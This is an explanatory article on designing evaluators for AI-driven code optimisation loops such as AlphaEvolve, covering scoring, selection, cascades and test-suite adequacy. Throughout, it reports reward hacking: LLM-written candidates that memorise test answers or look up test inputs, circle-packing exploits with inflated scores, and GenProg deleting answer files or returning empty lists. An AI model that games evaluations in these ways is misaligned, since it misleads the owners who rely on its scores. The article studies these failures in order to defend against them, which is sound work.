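# Designing evaluators for AI-driven code optimisation, and the limits of automated test suites

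## How an optimisation loop uses its evaluator

AI-driven code optimisation improves an existing program by automated trial and selection. A large language model (LLM) writes many altered versions of the program, called candidates. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs each candidate, checks its output and returns a score, which may be one number or a set of numbers. In selection, the system uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep, then asks the LLM to build on the high scorers. The cycle then repeats. Engineers use the method to make code faster or cheaper to run, and mathematicians use it to search for objects that a program can construct and measure.

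The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) present it as the successor to the laboratory's 2023 system, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, required each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, can run an evaluation for hours, and needs only thousands of samples. Its first results included a scheduling heuristic for Google's data centres and a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method.

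An open-source version, OpenEvolve, appeared within days of the white paper. Google now sells the method, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general availability on 9 July 2026, with testimonials from firms such as Klarna and JetBrains. The gains listed are large, but every figure comes from Google or its customers, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out.

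### One round of the loop

The user supplies a description of the problem, the evaluator, and a starting program with comment markers around the parts the model may change. In the commercial service, Google provides the models, the database of past candidates and the code that writes the prompts. The customer writes the evaluator and runs it on their own machines. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve only sends out programs and receives scores.

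Each round starts with the system drawing one earlier program from the database as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It assembles a prompt from their code, their scores, the user's background notes and a request for an improvement. The model replies with a diff, which lists passages to find and the text to replace them with. The system applies the diff to the parent to produce a new candidate.

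The evaluator compiles and runs each candidate program. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* sets out three tiers of checks: whether the code runs and is safe to run, whether it gives correct results, and how well it performs. Many evaluators run the slower checks only on candidates that do well on the faster ones. Higher scores are better by convention, so a delay of 120 milliseconds becomes a score of −120. The loop stores the candidate and its score in the database, and may include both in a later prompt to the model.

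Selection is usually probabilistic, so programs other than the top scorer can also become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports experiments using OpenEvolve, with settings that draw 70% of parents from the top fifth of the population and 30% from the rest. These settings divide the population into five separate "islands" so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. After every 50 candidates, each island copies the best tenth of its programs to its neighbours. A high-scoring program therefore tends to have more descendants, which eventually spread to every island.

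Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025) describes a run that tried to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The starting program arranged the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal layout had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid had reached 2.32. The developers then changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, and a candidate that called a standard numerical optimiser reached 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

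### What the score stands in for

A program's owner wants it to give correct answers, faster or at lower cost, on the inputs it receives in real use. No evaluator measures this true objective directly, because real use lies in the future and includes more inputs than anyone can run. The evaluator instead measures a proxy made up of some tests and timings.

The tests need a test oracle, which is a way to check whether an output is right, such as a stored answer or a trusted second program. The timings need a workload (the inputs and operating conditions of the run) and a baseline (the existing program, properly configured). A candidate "at 1.2×" does the baseline's work 1.2 times as fast.

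An evaluator makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that is wrong or worse in real use, and a false rejection when it fails one that is correct and better. For example, suppose a function sorts customer records by age, and the oracle compares its output with a stored list. A faster version that puts two 40-year-olds in the opposite order fails the comparison, although the owner may not care which comes first.

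These errors do not cost the same. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a system generates many independent attempts at a task and submits one that an imperfect checker accepts. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, τ the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, the chance that its pick is correct approaches

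τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

as the number of attempts grows, and no amount of further sampling lifts it higher. With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the ceiling is 91%. With f = 0 it is 100%, even if the checker throws away half of the good attempts. So false rejections on their own mostly cost time, while false acceptances put a limit on what the search can deliver. (The exception is an oracle that rejects every member of some family of good programs. More sampling does not bring those back.)

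### A sorting function under three evaluators

Take a company that wants a faster function for sorting lists of whole numbers. The figures here are invented. Its search turns up three versions:

- One sorts every list properly and runs at 1.2×.
- One passes the values through a data structure that cannot hold repeats, so it silently drops duplicates. It runs at 1.6×.
- One contains a table of the test lists with their sorted answers. It looks up the answer, runs at 10×, and hands any other list back unsorted.

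The company's first evaluator tests each version on ten fixed lists, none of which happens to contain a repeated number. The lists and their correct answers are in a file that the model can read. Every version passes and is scored on speed, and the version that memorised the answers wins. An engineer then adds lists with repeated numbers. The version that drops duplicates now fails, but the next version that memorises the answers still passes by storing a longer table.

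A better evaluator generates new lists for each candidate, with many repeated numbers. It checks that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A candidate's speed counts only if it passes these checks in full.

| Version | Speed on the fixed tests | Fixed lists, no repeats | Fixed lists with repeats | Fresh lists with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
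| Correct | 1.2× | passes | passes | passes and wins |
| Drops duplicates | 1.6× | passes | fails | fails |
| Memorises the tests | 10× | passes and wins | passes and wins | fails |

An evaluator for a sorting program must check both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the second check was missing. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, which repairs buggy code by evolution and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order.

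The evaluator also has to time the code on fresh inputs. A subtler memorising version could fall back on the old sorting code for any list missing from its table. It would sort every list correctly and so pass every correctness check. Only timing it on new lists would show that it is no faster than the baseline.

### Why selection magnifies a flaw

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, and Lehman and colleagues apply it to evolved programs. Passing the tests is decent evidence about a program that a competent person wrote to do the job, but much weaker evidence about one that a search picked out of thousands because it passed.

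The sorting example shows how much weaker. Keep the first, weak evaluator, and suppose that of every 1,000 candidates 100 are correct at 1.2×, ten drop duplicates, one memorises the tests, and the rest fail or bring no gain. Someone who evaluates one candidate runs a risk of one in a thousand of being fooled by a memorised table. A search that keeps the top scorer faces quite different odds, which follow from Iyengar's formula for that kind of selection:

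| Candidates scored | Correct version wins | Duplicate-dropper wins | Memorising version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 59% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% |
| 6,000 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

In the first two rows, the remainder is the chance that no candidate brings any gain. The last row uses a realistic number of candidates, since Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 in three weeks. The chance of a correct winner peaks at about 71% after 22 candidates, and every further candidate lowers it.

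*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested repeated sampling with real unit tests and penalised false positives, such as code that passes its tests but has subtle bugs. It found that further sampling soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

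The loop therefore depends on how reliable its evaluator is at the very top of the score range. In the sorting example, 111 of every 1,000 candidates pass with a gain, and 100 of those are correct, so the evaluator looks about 90% reliable. But none of the candidates that score 10× are correct, and a long search ends up choosing one of them. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top scorer is correct converges to the share of correct programs in the highest score band that any candidate reaches.

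The table treats candidates as independent draws, but in a real loop they depend on earlier candidates, which probably makes things worse. Once a memorising program enters the database with the best score, the system draws it as a parent and includes its code in prompts. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection in this way. They ran the circle-packing problem with and without a second AI agent that reviewed candidates for exploits. Without the reviewer, runs with the stronger of their two models ended with top scores above 10 billion, while the best human packing scores 2.634.

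After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best valid packing from those runs scored 2.63599, the same as the best with the reviewer. The exploits ranked first but didn't stop the search from finding good candidates, at least on this one problem with two runs per condition. Discarding an exploit is easy when it scores 10 billion, but a sorting function that falsely appears 10× faster could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

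For larger programs, the evidence on selection is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which exercised features one at a time. A second set, which combined those features, served as a held-out check, which is a test or workload that gives the search no feedback. With the agent Codex, always keeping the candidate that scored best on the visible tests produced the largest gap between visible and held-out results. With another agent, OpenCode, a tree search produced the largest gap.

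### Honest bugs, overfitting and reward hacking

A bad candidate can earn a good score for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The candidate that drops duplicates is an ordinary attempt at the task that contains a mistake, and a test with repeated numbers exposes it.

Overfitting means that gains on the measured cases do not carry over to others. For example, an optimisation loop might tune a sorting function to lists of 1,000 numbers because every test list has that length. The function would still sort every list correctly, but it would run slower in production, where most lists hold twenty numbers. Timing it on lists of different lengths would reveal the slowdown, which correctness tests do not detect.

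Reward hacking means raising the score through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. The memorising version does this, and it is also an extreme case of overfitting, so the two categories overlap. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern but gives no rate. One participant's run produced a new type of list with a different meaning of "length". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem when an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points instead of everywhere.

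The term does not imply intent. GenProg, which used genetic programming and no language model, still produced a candidate that deleted the files holding the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to all the others. When another project capped processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

Whether more capable models make the problem better or worse depends on which failures are counted. In the circle-packing runs of Ishibashi and colleagues, the reviewing agent flagged about 8% of the stronger model's candidates as exploits, and 17% when the model could also query the history of past trials. It flagged none of the smaller model's candidates. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, with wider gaps between visible and held-out results for weaker models. However, their gap includes every held-out failure, from a 2,900-line "compiler"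 that looked up memorised test inputs to a legitimate program whose features work individually but fail in combination. A stronger model may well write fewer broken programs but find more ways to exploit the evaluator.

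## Turning production requirements into a score

An evaluator can only check requirements that someone has stated, and the owner of a live system has rarely written them all down. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves the choice of measures to the customer, because the right ones depend on the business. Everyone usually agrees that the code should run faster, but the other requirements are scattered across contracts, old incident reports and the memories of its maintainers.

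In an invented example, an online shop's search service answers queries in 40 milliseconds on average. A candidate that cuts the average to 25 milliseconds could still be a poor choice if one query in every hundred takes two seconds. A page that needs 100 queries would then have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of waiting for at least one slow one. An average doesn't show the delay of the slowest requests, which engineers call tail latency.

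The candidate might also load the whole catalogue into memory, or show a blank page instead of an error when the stock database goes down. It might reorder the fields in a reply that an old phone app reads by position. Its code might also be too tangled for anyone on the team to repair, which is one reason maintainers reject patches that pass every test.

### Sorting the requirements

The work starts with a list. Useful places to look are service agreements, past outages, the alerts that wake engineers at night, the programs that call this one, and the objections reviewers have raised to earlier changes. Four questions, taken in order, then sort each item:

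1. Does judging it take a person? Then it goes to human review.
2. Is it a yes-or-no matter, where "no" makes the candidate worthless? Then it is a hard gate, a check that a candidate must pass in full before its performance can count.
3. Is it a quantity with a limit, where beating the limit brings nothing? Then it is a constraint.
4. Is more always better? Then it is an objective.

For the shop, the result might look like this:

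| Requirement | Class | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the same products as the present code | Hard gate | Compare the two programs' answers |
| Reports an error when the stock database is down | Hard gate | Switch off a test database, then query |
| Works with the old phone app | Hard gate | Replay recorded requests from the app |
| Answers 99% of queries within 200 milliseconds | Constraint | Load test |
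| Uses at most 4 GB of memory | Constraint | Peak memory during the load test |
| Uses little processor time per query | Objective | Load test |
| Leaves code that the team can maintain | Human review | An engineer reads the finalists |

A requirement's class depends on circumstances. Memory is a constraint here because the shop's servers have 4 GB to spare, so the shop gains nothing if the program uses only 3 GB. If the shop could switch to smaller, cheaper servers, memory would become an objective. It also helps to check the existing program against the list of requirements. If it breaks a "hard gate" and nobody has ever complained, the gate is probably too strict.

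Google Cloud requires a score that a program can compute without human input, so people can review candidates only after the search or between runs. The search therefore gets no feedback on qualities that reviewers look for, such as maintainability, which can get steadily worse while the score rises.

### Four ways to obtain a number

The AlphaEvolve guide from Google Cloud lists four methods of measurement:

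| Method | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | A formula gives the quantity from the candidate's output | The cost of a set of delivery routes |
| Performance or load test | The target is the speed, throughput or memory use of the code itself | Processor time per search query on production hardware |
| Deterministic surrogate or simulation | Direct measurement is expensive or noisy, and a reliable stand-in exists | A replay of recorded traffic with fixed random seeds |
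| Out-of-sample validation | The candidate produces a predictive model or a data pipeline | The error of a sales forecast on data withheld from training |

Many projects combine two of these methods, scoring every candidate with the faster one and then checking the best few with the slower one. If none of the four can produce a number, the first task is to build a surrogate or simulation that can.

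For qualities that people recognise but cannot write a formula for, the guide suggests conjoint analysis. An expert looks at pairs of outputs and picks the better one each time. A logistic regression then fits weights β to measurable features x of the outputs, so that

P(expert prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−β·(x_a − x_b))

and β·x becomes the score. The shop could use this to put a number on readability, with features such as function length and depth of nesting. The fitted formula is only trustworthy for code resembling the pairs the expert saw, though, and a long search may well leave that range.

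Google's documents differ on whether an LLM should do such grading directly. Novikov and colleagues describe using separate LLM calls to grade traits such as simplicity, then adding the grades to the scores or discarding programs that fall short. The later guide advises against using a raw LLM grade as the live score because it is slow, noisy and prone to reward hacking. That advice seems right for anything that affects selection thousands of times, but using an LLM to help sort a dozen finalists carries much less risk.

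### Combining several measurements

**Weighted sums.** The simplest combination adds the measurements up, for instance with A for accuracy, L for latency and M for memory:

score = w₁A − w₂L − w₃M

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends dividing each measurement by its value for the starting program, so that they all begin at 1. Otherwise a latency of 120 milliseconds far outweighs an accuracy between 0 and 1. The document also recommends sums over ratios such as A/(L·M), which change sharply when the denominator is small.

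Each set of weights fixes an exchange rate between requirements, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the shop scores candidates by −L/L₀ − 0.5·M/M₀, where L and M are the candidate's latency and memory use, and L₀ and M₀ are those of the existing program. The existing program scores −1.5. A candidate with half the latency and double the memory also scores −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the score treats the two as equally good. If one term is much easier to raise than the others, a search may also neglect the rest. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* suggests lowering that term's weight and allowing two or three trial runs for calibration.

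**Constrained objectives.** Here the evaluator maximises one quantity among the candidates that respect every limit:

maximise speed(x), subject to latency₉₉(x) ≤ 200 ms, memory(x) ≤ 4 GB and all gates passing

where latency₉₉ is the time within which 99% of queries finish. *GPU Kernel Optimization Beyond Full Builds* (2025) uses this form for programs that run on graphics processors. A candidate's output must first match that of the current baseline, and the fastest of the matching candidates becomes the baseline for the next round. (Because the reference changes each round, small tolerated differences could add up, so a final comparison with the original program is wise.) Limits are easier to defend than weights, since an engineer can say where 4 GB comes from.

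**Ordered scores.** An ordered, or lexicographic, score compares candidates on the most important measure and consults the next one only to break ties. Google Cloud gives an example for a program that plays a game:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

The fraction never exceeds 1, so the second term is always worth less than one match. The points still separate candidates that have won equally often, so the search can detect progress between wins. This works because matches come in whole numbers. With a continuous measure such as speed, exact ties are rare and the second measure would almost never affect the ranking, so the evaluator should first round speeds into bands of, say, 5%.

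**Pareto fronts.** One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With every measure mᵢ arranged so that higher is better,

a dominates b if mᵢ(a) ≥ mᵢ(b) for all i, and mⱼ(a) > mⱼ(b) for some j

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. It can include compromises that no weighted sum would rank first. Suppose three programs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on speed and memory saving. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but with weights that add up to 1, the third always scores 0.45 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more.

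Google Cloud advises using three to five measures. If the measures were independent, a randomly chosen program would beat another on every measure with probability 1/2ᵏ for k measures. That is one in eight for three measures and about one in a thousand for ten, so with ten nearly every program is on the Pareto front and there is little basis for selecting among them. Within that limit, extra measures can help even an owner who cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several measures often improved the result on the one that mattered, perhaps because the prompts then contained more varied programs.

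Someone still has to choose a program from the Pareto front by deciding how much extra memory use is acceptable to save a millisecond, but they can now compare actual programs.

### When a penalty is too small

A common shortcut is to treat correctness as one more term in the sum. Take

score = speedup − 10 × failure rate

A program that runs at 3× and fails 2% of its tests scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. A correct program at 1.5× scores 1.5 and loses. Google Cloud warns that a penalty of this kind can make it pay to ignore a constraint, and recommends raising the weight "substantially". For this pair the necessary weight w is easy to find:

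3 − 0.02w < 1.5, so w > 75

A weight that separates these two programs may not separate the next two. With n tests, the smallest possible failure rate is 1/n. If the fastest candidate could reach a speedup of S, and the owner would rather keep the existing program at 1× than accept a wrong one, the weight has to satisfy

w > n(S − 1)

With a top speedup of 10×, the penalty weight must be more than 450 for 50 tests and more than 4,500 for 500 tests. An engineer who sets the weight at 80 and later extends the suite from 50 tests to 500 therefore weakens the penalty for each failed test. A program with a 3× speedup that fails one test then loses only 0.16 and scores 2.84.

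The speedup S is also hard to bound, because a wrong program can be arbitrarily fast, for example by doing no work and returning nothing. The evaluator could cap the speedup it counts, but a hard gate on correctness solves the problem without a weight to tune.

### Averaging over workloads

A candidate rarely speeds up every workload equally. Suppose it runs at 4×, 1× and 0.7× on three of them. The summary figure depends on the method:

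| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9× | The average of the three ratios |
| Geometric mean, (4 × 1 × 0.7)^(1/3) | 1.41× | The typical ratio, whichever program is the baseline |
| Harmonic mean | 1.12× | Total time, if the old program spent equal time on each |
| Worst case | 0.7× | The users who lose most |

The arithmetic mean of ratios can give contradictory results. If program A is twice as fast as B on one workload and half as fast on another, its speedups over B are 2× and 0.5×, with a mean of 1.25×. But B's speedups over A are 0.5× and 2×, so each program appears 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1× in both directions. *How not to lie with statistics*, a classic article on benchmarking, recommends the geometric mean for normalised results to avoid such contradictions.

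The geometric mean is still the wrong figure for someone who pays for processor time. Suppose the old program spent 10% of its time on each of the first two workloads and 80% on the third, and the new one runs them at 4×, 1× and 0.7× the old speed. The new program then takes 0.1/4 + 0.1/1 + 0.8/0.7 = 1.27 times as long overall, so the owner's bill rises by 27% even though the geometric mean is 1.41×. An owner who knows the production mix should weight by time, and can add a constraint such as "no workload below 0.95×" to protect users of the workload that slows down most. The geometric mean is a reasonable default when the mix is unknown.

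### Hard gates and partial credit

The Google Cloud guide appears to contradict itself on correctness. One page says to treat correctness as a hard gate, separate from the reward, and to give an incorrect candidate a failure score however fast it runs. It calls this the primary defence against candidates that game the measure. Another page says that a program passing four tests out of five should receive 0.8, because otherwise AlphaEvolve ignores it and loses useful feedback. That page also recommends soft penalties even for hard system constraints.

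A correctness gate keeps a wrong program from winning. Partial credit helps the search find the broken programs that are closest to working, which matters most when working programs are rare. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a way to use both. The share of tests passed feeds into a penalty, and only correct programs go on to the performance tests.

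The numbers need care, though. An evaluator that follows the guide literally could give a correct program with a latency of 120 milliseconds a score of −120 and a broken one a score of 0.8, and the broken program would win. One formula that avoids this, with p for the share of tests passed, is

score = speedup, if p = 1
score = p − 1, if p < 1

Every broken program then scores below zero, and every correct program scores above zero. A program that passes 98% of its tests scores −0.02, so it ranks above one that passes half of its tests and below the slowest correct program.

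This formula throws away how fast the broken program was. Ping, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *COEVO*, argue that this information is worth keeping. Their system writes circuit designs from a description in English and treats correctness as a fourth measure on a Pareto front, alongside chip area, delay and power. A fast design with one bug can therefore stay in the population. To stop broken designs from taking over, the share of tests that a design must pass in order to survive rises with each generation t out of G:

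θ(t) = 0.25 + 0.75 × (t/G)²

Over ten generations, the requirement rises from 26% in the first to 44% in the fifth, 73% in the eighth and 100% in the last. In one run, a first-generation design passed 86% of its tests and already beat the reference by around 20% on area, delay and power. The next generation fixed its bug and kept the savings. By the end of the run, the design used 60% less power than the reference.

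Across 49 designs, the full system produced 48 working circuits and beat the best rival system on 37. Without the rising threshold, the working circuits fell to 45 and the wins to 32. When Ping and colleagues replaced the Pareto ranking with a split into correct and incorrect plus a weighted sum, the wins fell to 26. Because this changed two things at once, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the split. How informative partial credit is also depends on the tests used to assign it. Working circuits fell furthest, to 43, when the system went back to the benchmark's own tests, which are fewer and give less detailed feedback.

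The opposite policy also works. *REvolution* (2025), one of the rivals in that comparison, gives every incorrect circuit a score of minus infinity and ranks the correct ones by a weighted sum of savings in power, area and clock period. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-source optimisation systems on ten computer-systems problems, using two models for each, which gave 20 cases. OpenEvolve, which has no correctness gate, found the best solution in nine cases, and ShinkaEvolve, which builds only on correct programs, did so in eight. This is weak evidence because the systems differ in many other ways, but it doesn't suggest that either policy is much better.

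So partial credit can steer the search, as long as the final choice is limited to fully passing programs (p = 1). How much it helps probably depends on the starting point. Ping and colleagues began with a description and no circuit, so early designs were often broken. A team speeding up existing code starts with a correct program and can always build on it.

Partial credit can reward a program that ignores the query. If 80% of the shop's test queries should find no products, a program that always answers "nothing found" scores 0.8. To remove that reward, the evaluator can balance the tests, or group them and use the weakest group's score.

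### Evaluation cascades

A full evaluation may be far too slow to run on every candidate. Google Cloud suggests limiting each evaluation to about ten minutes. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, which would fit into ten minutes if 600 machines shared the work. Most teams don't have that many machines, so they use a cascade, running the slow checks only on candidates that do well on the fast ones.

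Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates. Compiling one and trying a few inputs takes five seconds, the correctness tests take a minute, and the load test takes ten. Running everything on every candidate would take 185 hours. If 600 candidates survive the first stage and 100 survive the second, the total is

1,000 × 5 s + 600 × 60 s + 100 × 600 s = 101,000 s, or 28 hours

The drawback of this saving is that an early stage can reject a good candidate. This can happen with an early speed test, but not with a sound correctness test, since any program that fails one is wrong. For example, a candidate for the shop might first build an index of the catalogue. On a sample of 1,000 products, building the index takes more time than it saves, but on the full million the index makes the search three times faster. A quick test on the small sample would reject this candidate and every later one built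 on the same idea. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that the biases of early evaluators can grow over time in this way, because they influence which candidates the search explores next.

Measurement noise also causes good candidates to be rejected. If two early speed tests each wrongly reject 10% of the better candidates they receive, 19% of the better candidates never reach the last stage. This matters little when a search produces many good candidates, but it matters a lot when the search produces only one.

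One safeguard against a threshold set too high is to promote the best candidate anyway. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) evolves learning algorithms, and a full evaluation of one candidate takes 4 to 10 hours on a graphics processor. Candidates first get a short training run of 50,000 steps, and the best ones go on to 200,000 and then a million. As long as the budget for the second stage lasts, the best candidate of each round moves up from the short run even if it misses the threshold, so a threshold that is too high can slow the search but can't leave the second stage without candidates.

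Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoP&R*, measured what a cascade is worth in chip design. Their system evolves the formula that placement software uses to position components on a chip. Every valid candidate goes through the placement software, some go on to a quick estimate of signal timing, and a few reach the router, which plans the actual wiring. These are the results on four chip designs:

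| Policy | Router runs | GPU-hours | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 0 | 5 | 2.68 |
| Cascade | 24 | 32 | 4.87 |
| Router for every valid candidate | 68 | 64 | 3.14 |

The quick check alone used the least compute and did worst, as expected. Routing everything used twice as much compute as the cascade but did worse, which is odd because the router gives more accurate measurements. The comparison suggests that a well-chosen cascade need not sacrifice quality, but one comparison on four designs isn't enough to conclude that more measurement does harm.

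Chen and colleagues also audited their timing estimate before relying on it. They made small changes to placements and checked whether the estimate rose and fell with the later measurements, and whether it added information beyond the wire length they already had. The estimate could influence selection only if it passed both checks; otherwise it was used only to break ties or was ignored. Without this audit, the final score fell from 4.87 to 3.86. Any team with a quick early check can run a similar test by sending a few dozen varied candidates through both stages and comparing the rankings.

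### Whether the number is worth raising

A well-built score can still measure something that doesn't matter. The engineer Marc Brooker raised this objection to *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, in *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?* *Barbarians at the Gate* argues that performance problems in computer systems suit AI-driven search because they come with reliable verifiers, since one can run the system on a set workload and see whether it got faster.

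Brooker, who builds databases at Amazon Web Services, agrees that reliable verifiers matter and expects testing to become the most important part of software engineering. He objects to "number go up" research, in which researchers improve a figure without asking whether it matters. His example is TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that he considers mostly meaningless because it represents real workloads so poorly. He says both academic and commercial systems have overfitted to it. He argues that choosing a problem takes more experience and taste than optimising a solution, and that academic research is already short of good problems. Easier optimisation could therefore bring "100x more papers and 10x less insight".

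*Barbarians at the Gate* partly addresses this by acknowledging that systems research is not only about performance. It reports that performance algorithms are the core contribution of just over a third of papers at leading conferences. It also argues that the new tools do not change how hard it is to choose a problem. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up about 40% of research time, and the paper predicts that researchers will spend the time they save on choosing and formulating problems.

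Brooker answers that free time does not supply the judgement. The paper's figures suggest that preparation is already the bottleneck. Its searches ran for 40 minutes to 12 hours, while researchers typically took from a few hours to a few days to prepare the prompts, evaluators and experiments.

The objection has less force for a company optimising its own service. Brooker blames the shortage of good problems partly on researchers' distance from the people who use their systems, whereas a company can learn what matters from its bills, outages and complaints. It can still choose the wrong thing to measure. If the shop's search function accounts for 5% of the processor time it pays for, tripling the function's speed saves about 3% of the bill, however carefully the team designed the score.

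## Judging how much a test suite proves

A correctness gate rejects only the wrong programs that its tests catch. Most teams begin an optimisation search with the existing program's tests. Two common ways to judge such a suite are to measure how much of the program it runs and to count how many mistakes deliberately added to the program it catches.

### Line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

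Suppose the online shop charges 5 euros for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of 50 euros or more:

```python
def delivery(total, member):
    charge = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur during the tests. A single test with a 60-euro order from a non-member runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the condition has only been true, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with a 20-euro order from a non-member makes the condition false, which raises branch coverage to 100% too.

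Neither figure would change if the tests called the function and ignored its result. Even if both tests check the charge, they accept a candidate that charges members, or one that charges for an order of exactly 50 euros.

Mutation testing can reveal both weaknesses. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the suite on each altered version, or mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. Here are five mutants of the delivery function. The last column shows the results with two tests added, an order of exactly 50 euros from a non-member and a 20-euro order from a member.

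| Mutant | Two tests, result ignored | Two tests, result checked | Four tests, result checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 6 instead of 5 | survives | killed | killed |
| Charges 1 instead of 0 | survives | killed | killed |
| "or" becomes "and" | survives | killed | killed |
| ">=" becomes ">" | survives | survives | killed |
| Ignores membership | survives | survives | killed |
| **Line and branch coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
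| **Mutation score** | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, if a loop counts up by one and stops when its counter equals 10, changing the condition to "10 or more" makes no difference. No algorithm can identify every such mutant, so someone has to inspect the ones that survive.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to catch faults. They drew 31,000 random subsets, each of 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Subsets with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation dropped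 to low or moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage were little better as predictors than line coverage.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, reported a more favourable result for coverage. Across a large set of open-source projects, line coverage predicted mutation kills better than block, branch or path coverage did. The two papers address different questions, because Inozemtseva and Holmes compared many suites for the same program, while this one judged one suite per project, as most developers must. An engineer with one suite can still learn something from low coverage, because tests cannot catch a bug in code they never run. High coverage is much weaker evidence that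 the suite is good.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later proposed a way to estimate the probability that a suite meeting a given target exposes a given fault. This probability is closer to what the owner of an evaluator needs to know.

Optimisation adds a complication that did not arise in these studies, because coverage and mutation score apply only to the program they were measured on, and each candidate is a different program. If a candidate for the sorting function contains a special routine for lists of more than 10,000 numbers, a suite with perfect coverage of the old code may never run that routine. It is therefore worth measuring coverage again on the finalists' own code and reading any block that no test has run.

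### Where the right answers come from

Every test needs an input and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right. A script can generate a million delivery orders as inputs in seconds. The oracle problem is that for most inputs nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out may be as hard as writing the program. A person can easily check that a 20-euro order costs 5 euros to deliver, but can't tell by looking whether a route for 300 vans is the cheapest.

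In an optimisation project, the existing program can supply an expected answer for any input. But the new program must then reproduce the old one's bugs and incidental behaviour, such as the order in which it lists two customers of the same age. Stored answers have the same weakness if they came from running the old program. A looser oracle, such as "the program finished without an error", avoids this problem but accepts far too many wrong answers.

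### Automatic repairs that passed and were wrong

GenProg, the evolutionary program-repair system that once made a sorting program pass its tests by returning an empty list, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches, the changes it made to the code, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts had checked only the program's exit code, a number that signals whether it ended normally. Qi and colleagues found that GenProg had produced correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs.

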